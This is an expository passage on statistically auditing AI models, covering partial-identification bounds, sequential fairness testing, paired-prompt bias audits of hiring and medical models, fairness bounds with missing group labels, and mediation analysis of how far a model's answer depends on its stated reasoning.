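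The number of types doubles with each added name, so three names give eight types and ten give 1,024. If the loan model approved 50% of applications under a third name, the share of runs in which the decision depends on which of the three names is used would lie between 0.12 and 1.00.

In 2024, Guilherme Duarte, Dean Knox and colleagues published autobounds, a program that automates this procedure. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. The user supplies an estimand, a diagram of which variables may affect which, any further assumptions and the data. The program lists the response types and searches for the lowest and highest possible values of the estimand. It can handle missing data and measurement error in the same calculation, so a loan auditor could include the queries that a safety classifier declined. The 2026 version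 also returns the two mixtures of response types that produce the bounds, which show why a range is wide. The program's main limitation is that it needs variables with a finite number of values, so it has to sort continuous outcomes into bins.

Knowing part of the causal structure can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) adds this knowledge to the linear program as constraints. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) replaces the optimisation with a neural network trained on simulated data. In tests with two yes-or-no variables and 400 observations, the network's ranges were as narrow on average as those from an established sampling method, and it took 25 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. Bellot and Dhir designed it for observational data, so an auditor who can set the name has less need of it.

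### Adding assumptions

An assumption adds a condition to the linear program. Monotonicity is the assumption that an effect never runs in the opposite direction. Here it would mean that name A never turns an approval into a rejection, so the "B only" share is zero. The share of flips would then be exactly 0.07 and the probability of necessity exactly 0.11.

*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) obtains single values by assuming either monotonicity or the independence behind the count of differing pairs, and warns that both assumptions may fail in practice. Repeated queries show that monotonicity fails in the loan example. The model approves personal loans less often under name A, so at least 13% of all decisions must favour name B.

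A less drastic option is to let an assumption fail for a limited share of cases. Cooper and colleagues build this into autobounds with a parameter θ, the largest share of cases that may violate the assumption. At θ = 0 the assumption holds for every case, and at θ = 1 it imposes no restriction. In the loan example, each percentage point of θ raises the upper bound on flips by two percentage points, until the bound reaches the limit set by the data.

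| Assumption | Flips, overall rates | Flips, rates by loan type | Probability of necessity, overall rates | Probability of necessity, rates by loan type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07–0.83 | 0.33–0.77 | 0.11–0.73 | 0.32–0.68 |
| At most 15% of decisions favour name B | 0.07–0.37 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.11–0.35 | 0.32–0.35 |
| No decision favours name B (monotonicity) | 0.07 | Contradicted by the data | 0.11 | Contradicted by the data |

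An audit report could use this layout, with the assumption-free range in the first row and each later row naming the assumption that narrows it. Readers who reject an assumption can use the last row they accept. Without the rates by loan type, the bottom row, which is wrong, would look like the most precise result in the table.

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) uses another intermediate assumption, that the two potential outcomes are positively correlated. For loans, this would mean that runs approved under one name tend to be approved under the other. With the overall rates, the assumption lowers the upper bound on flips from 0.83 to 0.49. It can fail, even though a good application should be good under any name. If decisions under the two names were independent within each loan type, the overall correlation would be slightly negative, because business loans do better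 under name A and personal loans under name B.

Cooper and colleagues show that a single assumption can change a causal conclusion. In a simulated study of whether college makes people more likely to vote, the true effect was 13 percentage points. A standard adjustment for family background gave 72 points, because it assumed that nothing else influenced both college and voting. Without that assumption, the bounds were −16 to 84 points. Assuming only that people from richer families would vote more on average, whatever their education, raised the lower bound to 10 points and so established that the effect was positive. They also reanalysed a real study of whether voting is habit-forming, and found that allowing even a slight violation of one assumption removed support for the study's main claim.

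### Margins of error for a range

Each bound has its own margin of error. In the loan example, the standard error is 0.022 at both ends of the flip range. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors turns 0.07–0.83 into about 0.027–0.873.

Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that such an interval can have either of two aims. It can cover the whole range between the true bounds, or only the true value of the estimand, which lies somewhere in that range. The second aim permits a narrower interval, because the true value can't be near both ends of a wide range at once. Their method replaces 1.96 with the number *C* that solves

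Φ(*C* + width of the range / standard error) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the standard error is the larger of the two. For a wide range *C* is about 1.645, and it rises to 1.96 as the width shrinks to zero. The loan interval becomes 0.034 to 0.866. The gain is tiny here, since the range itself is 0.76 wide and sampling error adds only about 0.04 at each end.

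Bounds also cause a technical problem because the maximums, minimums and absolute values in them have kinks, such as the one in |p1 − p0| where the two rates are equal. Near a kink, standard methods such as the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, can give intervals that are too narrow. Cooper and colleagues recalculate the bounds on many smaller samples, by default about 100 observations out of 1,000, and scale the variation to the full sample size. In simulations, this made the part of the interval due to sampling error 3.8 to 7.1 times narrower than in the original autobounds. They present the simulations as practical evidence for the method, not proof, and warn that it may do badly with 100 observations or fewer.

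### Stopping early

Queries cost money, so an auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first positive result would produce too many false positives, because each test is another opportunity for a significant result to arise by chance.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) avoids this with a test based on gambling. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and, for each successive pair of replies (one under each name), bets a fixed fraction of her money on name A doing better. She wins the stake if only name A gets an approval, loses it if only name B does, and otherwise keeps what she has. If name A has no advantage on average, she can't expect to make a profit, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, stop at $20 and still have a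 false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Statisticians call her running total an e-value, and *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to evaluating AI models.

At the loan model's overall rates, the best stake is about 14% of her money, and she would typically need around 600 pairs to reach $20. In a real test she wouldn't know the best stake in advance, so she would adjust it as she went and probably need more pairs.

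Regulators may tolerate a small gap, in which case the test has to show whether the gap exceeds the tolerance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this on small neural networks that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They set the tolerance at a five-point gap between men and women and ran each audit 20 times, with at most 4,000 queries per run. When the gap in positive predictions was about 17 points, the audits found a violation after roughly 200 queries. When it was about nine points, they took around 2,400, and 25% to 30% ended without a verdict. On a second measure, which compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000, two models had gaps of about eight points, and 70% to 80% of the audits were inconclusive. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim guaranteed error rates for their stopping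 rule.

The loan model's seven-point gap is even closer to a five-point tolerance. An auditor would need about 4,600 queries per name just to reduce the margin of error to two points.

An inconclusive audit leaves the starting presumption in place, so the choice of presumption matters. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur compare a test's null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Pitsiorlas and colleagues presume that the model complies. A law could instead presume a violation until the developer shows the gap is within the tolerance.

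Because the share of flips is at least as large as the gap, a test that finds a gap above five points also shows that the name changes more than 5% of decisions. If the lender instead claims that the name changes fewer than 20% of decisions, a test based on the two overall rates could neither confirm nor refute the claim, however many queries the auditor sent, because 20% lies between the bounds of 7% and 83%. Repeating each application would refute the claim by raising the lower bound to 33%.

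## Sensitivity to race, gender and other protected attributes

In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor changes only a cue to a protected attribute, such as a name or a pronoun, and measures how the model's output changes. Economists developed the design to study employers. As Gao and colleagues recount, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that, in Boston and Chicago, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

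### How a paired-prompt audit works

Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment followed the usual steps:

1. Collect the base cases. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and wrote four fictitious candidates for each.
2. Add the cue. They gave each candidate a Black-coded and a white-coded name from lists that economists had compiled for studies of employers.
3. Keep everything else the same. Every model received the same instruction.
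4. Send each version in a separate query and record the answer.
5. Subtract one answer from the other in each pair, then average the differences.
6. Calculate the margin of error. Four candidates for the same job don't provide four independent results, so Gao and colleagues treated each posting as one observation. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points around the 2.12-point gap.

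This procedure identifies the average effect of a textual cue over the mix of inputs the auditor sends, which may differ from the mix real users send.

The effect of a cue is not yet the effect of race. Write a prompt as x(*a*, *w*), where *a* is the attribute and *w* is the wording that conveys it. The audit identifies the average of

Y(x(Black, *w*₁)) − Y(x(white, *w*₀))

for the wordings tested. The claim that race affects the model's decisions is about *a* alone. It follows from the audit only if all wordings that convey the same *a* lead to the same output, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. *Compared to What?* argues that language models violate this condition, because every edit is a compound treatment that changes the attribute and the words at the same time.

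### What else a name conveys

A name can also suggest a person's class, age, religion or country of origin. Suppose a hiring model favours candidates from wealthy families, and the white-coded names in an audit sound wealthier than the Black-coded ones. The audit would show a racial gap even if race itself made no difference.

Some Chilean surnames are concentrated in Santiago's elite neighbourhoods, so they can be used to study the class signal separately. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames to test eight models. For each surname, the models divided 100 probability points among possible school and university backgrounds. Elite surnames received significantly more high-status points than common surnames in seven of the eight models, by as much as 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also received more than rare surnames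 with no elite connotation, so the models were not just reacting to unusual names.

The same models then scored applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. The results for the other three were borderline or imprecise, and none showed a consistent elite advantage. So a model can detect a class signal that has little or no effect on its scores. An auditor who finds a racial gap needs a test like this one to tell whether class explains it.

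Abdullah X also found that Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores when an application showed a surname, by 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. An audit that compared named applications with anonymous ones would therefore mix the effect of showing a name with the effect of the group the name suggests.

Individual names can have effects of their own. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had Google's Gemma 3 12B rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. It gave slightly higher ratings to every other group than to white men. The difference averaged 0.133 points when the white man was named Greg Baker, but only 0.010 when he was named Todd Walsh. If Young and Matthews had used Greg Baker as the only white male name, they would have attributed that name's effect to race and sex.

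Stating race outright avoids the class signal that a name can carry, but models trained to be careful about protected attributes may respond more cautiously to an explicit label than to a name. Young and Matthews cite a study by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions about the size and direction of bias. An auditor can use several cues and report the lowest and highest effects among them, though an untested cue could have an effect outside that range.

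### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

An auditor can check whether changing the gender in a prompt affects a model's output more than ordinary rewording does. *Compared to What?* describes this check on 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

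The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. On one question about medical triage, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, while those that changed 60% flipped 14%. A small gender edit would therefore look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase. For its main tests, *Compared to What?* uses paraphrases that change the same share of tokens as the edit.

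One of these tests revisited MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that medical models are sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions, two Llama models and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, and needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding expressive language. With five ways of measuring change, this made 120 comparisons with the paraphrase baseline. Only five were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five involved expressive language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

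Sending the unchanged prompt several times was not an adequate baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than the model's randomness, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

The method can still detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. In a more realistic test, Qwen3-32B judged whether each person in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, clear evidence of gender bias.

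That bias rarely changed the answer. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few were close enough to the dividing line for a shift of 0.5 to change the outcome. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases. The same bias could do more harm in a task with closer decisions. If a model were evenly split on an applicant, a shift of 0.5 would lower the chance of a yes from 50% to 38%.

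An effect larger than the paraphrase baseline shows that the model reacts to something specific in the edit, but that may not be gender or race. A name also carries information about class and origin, which a paraphrase doesn't change.

An attribute may still have an effect even if swapping it changes no more decisions than paraphrasing the prompt does. *Compared to What?* notes that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide real effects. It also notes that its medical samples were small. Flip rates also ignore direction. Suppose changing an applicant from a man to a woman flips 15% of decisions, all from approval to denial, while paraphrasing flips 14%, half in each direction. The flip rates are nearly the same, but the gender swap lowers the approval rate by 15 points and paraphrasing leaves it unchanged. An auditor should therefore compare average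 effects as well as flip rates.

By the same reasoning as the Fréchet bounds, anywhere from 0.8% to 14.9% of the MedQA cases could flip under the gender swap but not under the paraphrase. Subtracting the two rates therefore doesn't give the share of answers that depend on gender either. An auditor who keeps the results for each case can directly count the cases that flip only under the gender swap.

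A paraphrase baseline also doesn't excuse an individual decision. If a deterministic model rejects a woman's application and accepts an otherwise identical one from a man, changing the gender changed the outcome, even if rewording the application would have changed it too.

The most sensitive measures in *Compared to What?* compare the probabilities of the possible answers, so they need either grey-box access or many repeated queries.

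### Three audits from 2026

The hiring and pain audits above reached different verdicts, as did a third from the same year, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which covered hiring, lending and medical triage.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Phone screen | Job shortlist, credit approval or urgent care | Pain rating and opioid treatment |
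| Cue | Name | Name | Name, or stated race and sex |
| Base cases | 6,006 job postings, four pairs each | 12 profiles per field, each with 40 names | 56 patient cases |
| Models | 14, released 2023–2026 | 5 recent models | 17, in 24 configurations |
| Differences that survived correction | Racial gaps in 8 of 14 models | 0 of 36 | 0 of 1,386 |

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, besides its racial gap, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, but no later model significantly favoured white-coded names or men. Seven later models favoured Black-coded names even after correction, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap on race or gender.

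Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the format of the question affects the result. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, Martin Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran specified their main test for this reversal before collecting data, then sent 40,726 requests and did not find it. In hiring, models' treatment of Black-coded names differed between the two formats by 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17).

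That interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether they could rule out effects that large. When models rated job candidates from 1 to 5, Black-coded names received 0.047 points more than white-coded ones, which was about half Lukk's figure and not significant after correction. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places in a list of four. Lukk's largest effect was 0.067 places. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage, where the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places.

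List order affected rankings about as much as the candidates' names did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049. The uncertainty is too large to say which effect is bigger. Young and Matthews summarise this study as showing that the choice between rating and ranking had effects comparable to the demographic ones, but the comparable effect came from list position.

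Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a bias that their design had created. In a side test of different instructions, Black-coded names seemed to receive 0.32 points less than white-coded names under one wording. The schedule had accidentally put more of the Black-coded names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

An audit can also be too obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one profile with different names, the models gave all four the same rank every time. The ties could reflect caution about race, but the models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the cause could instead be the identical qualifications. Either way, this test can't measure a preference. The ranking results above come from lists in which the applicants' qualifications also varied.

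Young and Matthews wrote six cases of acute pain, took another 50 from Q-Pain, an existing set written by clinicians, and had models assess them. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single model configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, with reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men.

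The evidence is stronger for equal pain ratings than for equal treatment. For the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. For the decision to offer an opioid, Young and Matthews could show that the difference was below five percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons. Answers differed far more between models than between patient groups. The share of answers that gave a white man the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models, though differences in software and prompt format may explain some of that range.

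### Why the audits disagree

The largest racial gaps in the hiring experiment came from GPT-3.5-turbo and the small Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which the other two audits tested. The only model both hiring audits tested was Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black-coded names by a statistically significant 1.04 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran found a rating difference of 0.03 standard deviations in the same direction, with an interval that just reached zero. The two estimates are compatible, although only Gao and colleagues report a bias.

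The size of the measured gap also depends on the base cases. A name with a small effect on a model's judgement changes a yes-or-no decision only if the application is close to the cutoff. If 10% of the applications in one audit are that close and 1% in another are, the gap in the first could be ten times as large, even for the same model. Each gap would be correct for its own audit distribution. Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 postings and Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 hiring profiles, so the share of close decisions could easily differ between the two audits.

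An effect has to be much clearer to remain significant after correction for 1,386 comparisons than for 14, so stricter corrections make a finding of "no significant difference" more likely. The audits agree more on the direction of the differences than their headline findings about significance suggest. In recent models, the differences are mostly small, and those that come closest to significance usually favour Black applicants or patients.

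These results don't establish how the models behave with reasoning on. Gao and colleagues suppressed reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Vohra and Ravikiran turned it off wherever they could, but when they turned it on for two models, the advantage for Black-coded names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 rating points. Many users of current models can't turn reasoning off, so an audit without it may overstate the gap they would encounter.

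### Using fewer queries

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which chooses new queries based on the model's earlier answers, whereas most audits choose their inputs in advance. BAFA estimates how much better a model ranks examples from one group than from another. For each group, it measures the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. In hate speech detection, for instance, a positive example is a comment that is actually hateful.

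BAFA works in rounds:

1. Send a small starting sample to the audited model and record its scores.
2. Train two smaller language models to reproduce those scores within a set tolerance. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. Find the remaining inputs on which the two small models disagree most, and send those to the audited model.
4. Repeat until the two gaps are close enough together, then report the midpoint.

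Hartmann and colleagues compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws inputs at random from each group. On a hate speech detector they had deliberately biased, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to bring the error below 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify professions from biographies, BAFA needed 340 and stratified sampling 1,748. The advantage was smaller at a looser target of 0.05, where BAFA needed 148 queries for GPT-4.1-mini and stratified sampling 212.

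At the GPT-6 Astra prices and query lengths in the earlier hiring example, using BAFA for a single audit would save 1,408 queries, or only about $42. The reduction in queries matters more for an auditor who faces rate limits or has to repeat the audit for many groups and model updates.

BAFA also can't replace a paired-prompt audit, because it measures a difference in accuracy between groups, not the effect of changing a name. The auditor must already know the correct answer and the group for every example. BAFA's upper and lower limits depend on what the small models can imitate, so they are not sharp bounds.

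### When records omit group membership

Sometimes an auditor cannot query a system and has only records of its past decisions, which often leave out the protected attribute. US lenders, for instance, are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. A common workaround is to use census data to guess race from surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement.

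Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, worked out what an auditor can establish when no dataset links individual decisions to race. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and a proxy for race, such as area, and another with race and the same proxy. The estimand is the gap in approval rates between groups, which would be point-identified if the decision records included race.

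Within each area, the share of applicants who are both in the group and approved must lie between

max(0, group share + approval rate − 1) and min(group share, approval rate).

These are also Fréchet bounds, on the share of people who are both in the group and approved. Dividing them by the group's share of the area gives bounds on the group's approval rate.

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in an area where 90% of applicants belong to a protected group. Of every 100 applicants, 50 get loans, and at most 10 of those 50 are outside the group. Between 40 and 50 of the 90 group members must then get loans, so the group's approval rate is between 44% and 56%. If only 40% of applicants belong to the group, its approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

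An auditor needs good estimates of both groups' approval rates to measure the gap between them. In the area where one group has a 90% share, the approval rate for everyone else could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the gap could be as large as 56 points in either direction. The auditor therefore also needs areas where the other group forms the majority.

As an invented example, suppose half the applicants live in an area where 90% belong to the group and the lender approves 70% of applicants. The other half live in an area where 10% belong to the group and the lender approves 40%. Across both areas, the group's approval rate must be between 60% and 80%, and everyone else's between 30% and 50%. The gap is therefore between 10 and 50 percentage points in the group's favour, so the auditor can conclude that it exists without knowing any applicant's race.

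An auditor can get a single number for the gap by assuming that, within each area, approval doesn't depend on group membership. In the example, the gap would be 24 points. But that assumption rules out discrimination among people from the same area, which may be what the auditor wants to find out.

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Mortgage data include race, so they could compare the bounds with the true gaps. When they used applicants' county, income or both as proxies for race, the bounds were wide and always contained both the true gap and zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would not have narrowed the bounds much. In a second case study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to make the bounds narrow.

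The calculation doesn't depend on how the lender makes its decisions, so it would apply equally to a language model's decision logs. It measures a disparity in outcomes, not the causal effect of race on the model's decisions.

### When records omit need or merit

A gap in outcomes between groups might reflect a difference in need. For example, a hospital may give a drug to fewer patients in one group because that group is healthier. An auditor might therefore want to compare treatment rates only among patients who would die without the drug, but the auditor can't tell from any record which of the treated patients would have died without it.

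*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses records from before a treatment existed to find how many patients with given characteristics died without it. In the paper's example, 90 out of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients who needed treatment received it. That is a rate of 44% to 56%, by the same calculation as for the loans.

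The bounds get narrower if recorded characteristics predict both need and treatment. Suppose half the patients are older, 90% of older patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 80% of older patients, while both rates are 10% for younger patients. The overall rates alone show only that doctors treat between 0% and 90% of the patients who would die without treatment. Applying the formula to each age group and combining the results narrows the range to between 70% and 90%.

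This approach allows doctors to use any amount of information that the records omit. But it assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics face the same risk as in the earlier period. A new variant of a disease could break that assumption. It also assumes that, within each group, the recorded characteristics of patients in need have not changed.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, using US health records. To get narrower bounds, they limited how strongly unrecorded information could affect treatment. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment rates of those who would die without the drug and those who would not can differ by at most a factor of γ. If γ is 1, patients with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be treated, whatever their need. With no limit on γ, the bounds are the same as the original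 ones.

Among patients who would die without treatment, the rate for Black patients was lower than for white patients for any γ up to 1.12, and lower than for Asian patients for any γ up to 1.2. Above those values, the bounds overlap. To judge whether 1.12 is large, Byun and colleagues calculated the corresponding value for diabetes, a known risk factor for severe COVID-19, and got 1.09. An unrecorded factor as influential as diabetes therefore couldn't explain the gap between Black and white patients, but a slightly stronger factor, or several weaker ones together, might.

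The Paxlovid study did not examine an AI system, but a hospital could apply its method to a model that allocates a new service if the hospital had kept records from before the service began. Auditing loans by merit would instead require records from a period when the lender approved everyone, because a lender can observe repayment only among people who received loans.

### Explaining the racial gap in COMPAS scores

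COMPAS is a commercial algorithm, not a language model, that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica published the data, which researchers have since used to test many measures of fairness.

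Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, tried to divide the gap in scores into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect is the attribute's influence on the score with everything else held fixed. The indirect effect passes through something the attribute influences, such as a person's criminal record. The spurious effect comes from causes that the attribute and the score share, such as the neighbourhood where someone grew up.

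Historical records usually don't identify these effects. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm and their own background knowledge to draw a diagram of which variables may affect which. They then sampled thousands of causal models that fit both the diagram and the data, and reported ranges covering the middle 95% of the results. These ranges depend on how the method weights the possible models and leave out the most extreme 5% of results, so they are not sharp bounds.

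For race, the spurious effect on the chance of a score above 5 out of 10 was between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points, and the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero. The zeros follow from the diagram, which contains no causal path from race to the score. Without such a path, the whole observed gap of 25.4 points must be spurious. The data identify the size of that gap, so the width of the range reflects only the limited amount of data.

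That diagram is open to dispute. Rho and colleagues' own introductory example includes a judge whose racial bias affects a defendant's criminal record. If such bias affected the records of defendants in the COMPAS data, part of the gap would be an indirect effect of race. Under the diagram they used, COMPAS satisfies a common definition of counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing only a person's race would not change the prediction. They argue that the spurious effect may still be unfair, because it can make scores depend on factors such as a defendant's postcode.

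The ranges for age and sex were much wider. If defendants over 30 had been under 30 with the same criminal records, their chance of a high score would have been between 3 and 45 points higher. The range for the spurious effect of age was −26 to 32 points, so its direction is unknown. For sex, the diagram again ruled out a direct effect, and the range for the indirect effect was −2 to 17 points. An auditor who could submit the same defendant's details to COMPAS with different ages could measure the direct effect of age without the diagram.

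## Bounding how far an answer depends on the stated reasoning

The COMPAS study split the effect of an attribute into a direct part and a part that passes through another variable, such as a criminal record. A change to a language model's prompt can also affect the answer in two ways. It may change the reasoning the model writes, which then changes the answer, or it may change the answer without changing the reasoning text. Statisticians developed this method of separating effects, called mediation analysis, for medicine and social science.

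Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions. For each question, an auditor picks one option and adds a hint for it to the prompt, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". The model chooses that option 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The auditor wants to know how much of this 40-point rise passes through the reasoning. How precisely they can tell depends on whether the interface hides the reasoning, shows it or lets the auditor write it. The numbers are invented, and applying the statistical results to these interfaces is part of the illustration.

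### Total effect, direct effect and effect through the reasoning

The causal graph has two paths from the prompt to the answer:

prompt → reasoning → answer

prompt → answer

Let *x* be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't. R(*x*) is the reasoning the model writes for prompt *x*. Y(*x*, *r*) is 1 if the model chooses the hinted option given prompt *x* and reasoning *r*, and 0 otherwise.

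| Effect | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, R(1))] − E[Y(0, R(0))] | Add the hint and let the reasoning change with it |
| Direct effect | E[Y(1, R(0))] − E[Y(0, R(0))] | Add the hint but keep the reasoning as it would have been without it |
| Effect through the reasoning | E[Y(1, R(1))] − E[Y(1, R(0))] | Keep the hint and change only the reasoning, from the unhinted version to the hinted one |

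The effect through the reasoning and the direct effect add up to the total effect, which the experiment point-identifies at 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Both contain the same unknown, E[Y(1, R(0))], which is how often the model would choose the hinted option if its prompt contained the hint but its reasoning was what it would have written without one. If this mixed rate is *m*, the effect through the reasoning is 0.60 − *m* and the direct effect is *m* − 0.20.

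The two effects can have opposite signs. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancy, which can itself cause them. A hint could likewise directly raise the chance that a model picks an option while lowering it through the stated reasoning. The total effect might then be close to zero even though both paths affect the answer.

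An auditor could instead give both prompts the same fixed passage of reasoning. Pearl calls the resulting difference a controlled direct effect, and it can differ from the direct effect in the table. In Pearl's example, a drug works only with aspirin, and patients take aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug does nothing if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it works if the experimenter gives aspirin to treated and untreated patients alike. The result of a fixed-passage test similarly depends on which passage the auditor chose.

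### Depending on the text and reporting every cause

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use the same graph to separate three properties of a model's reasoning:

- It is sufficient if the text is enough to predict the answer.
- It is complete if, once the text is known, the prompt reveals nothing more about the answer.
- It is necessary if changing the text would change the answer.

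Reasoning can have any of these properties without the others. Necessity is the causal property, and Jia and colleagues point out that nobody can establish it from transcripts alone.

A common test adds a hint and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. Suppose the hint leads the model to write three arguments for option B, without mentioning the professor, and those arguments lead it to choose B. The whole 40-point effect passes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning omits the hint that caused it. Another model might mention the professor in its reasoning but would have answered B whatever that reasoning contained.

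Mediation analysis measures only how much the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and only for one change to the prompt. If the hint never alters the reasoning, the effect through the reasoning is zero, even when the answer always follows from what the model wrote. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the reasoning is irrelevant to the answer.

### When the reasoning is hidden

An interface that returns only answers gives no information about the mixed rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The effect through the reasoning is then between −0.40 and 0.60, and the direct effect is between −0.20 and 0.80.

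These bounds are sharp. At one extreme, *m* is 0, and the hint works only by changing the reasoning. At the other, *m* is 1, so the hinted model would always choose the hinted option if it kept its unhinted reasoning, but the reasoning it actually writes leads it to choose a different option 40% of the time.

Sending every question both with and without the hint doesn't help. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that an experimenter who randomises only the exposure can't separate its direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even if each subject experiences both conditions.

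### When the reasoning is visible

Now suppose the auditor can read the reasoning and records whether each text supports the hinted option. The reasoning supports that option in 20% of runs without the hint and 60% of runs with the hint. With the hint, the reasoning supports the option and the model chooses it in 55% of runs, and the model chooses it without supporting reasoning in another 5%.

A run here means one question with one draw of random numbers. If the hint never turns supporting reasoning into non-supporting reasoning, every run belongs to one of three types. The last column shows how much each type can contribute to the mixed rate.

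| Type of run | Share of runs | Supports without the hint | Supports with the hint | Contribution to *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always supports | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | 0.15–0.20 |
| Supports only with the hint | 0.40 | No | Yes | 0.00–0.40 |
| Never supports | 0.40 | No | No | 0.05 |

Switching to the unhinted reasoning doesn't change the code for runs that never support the option. If we assume for now that their answers also stay the same, these runs contribute the observed 0.05.

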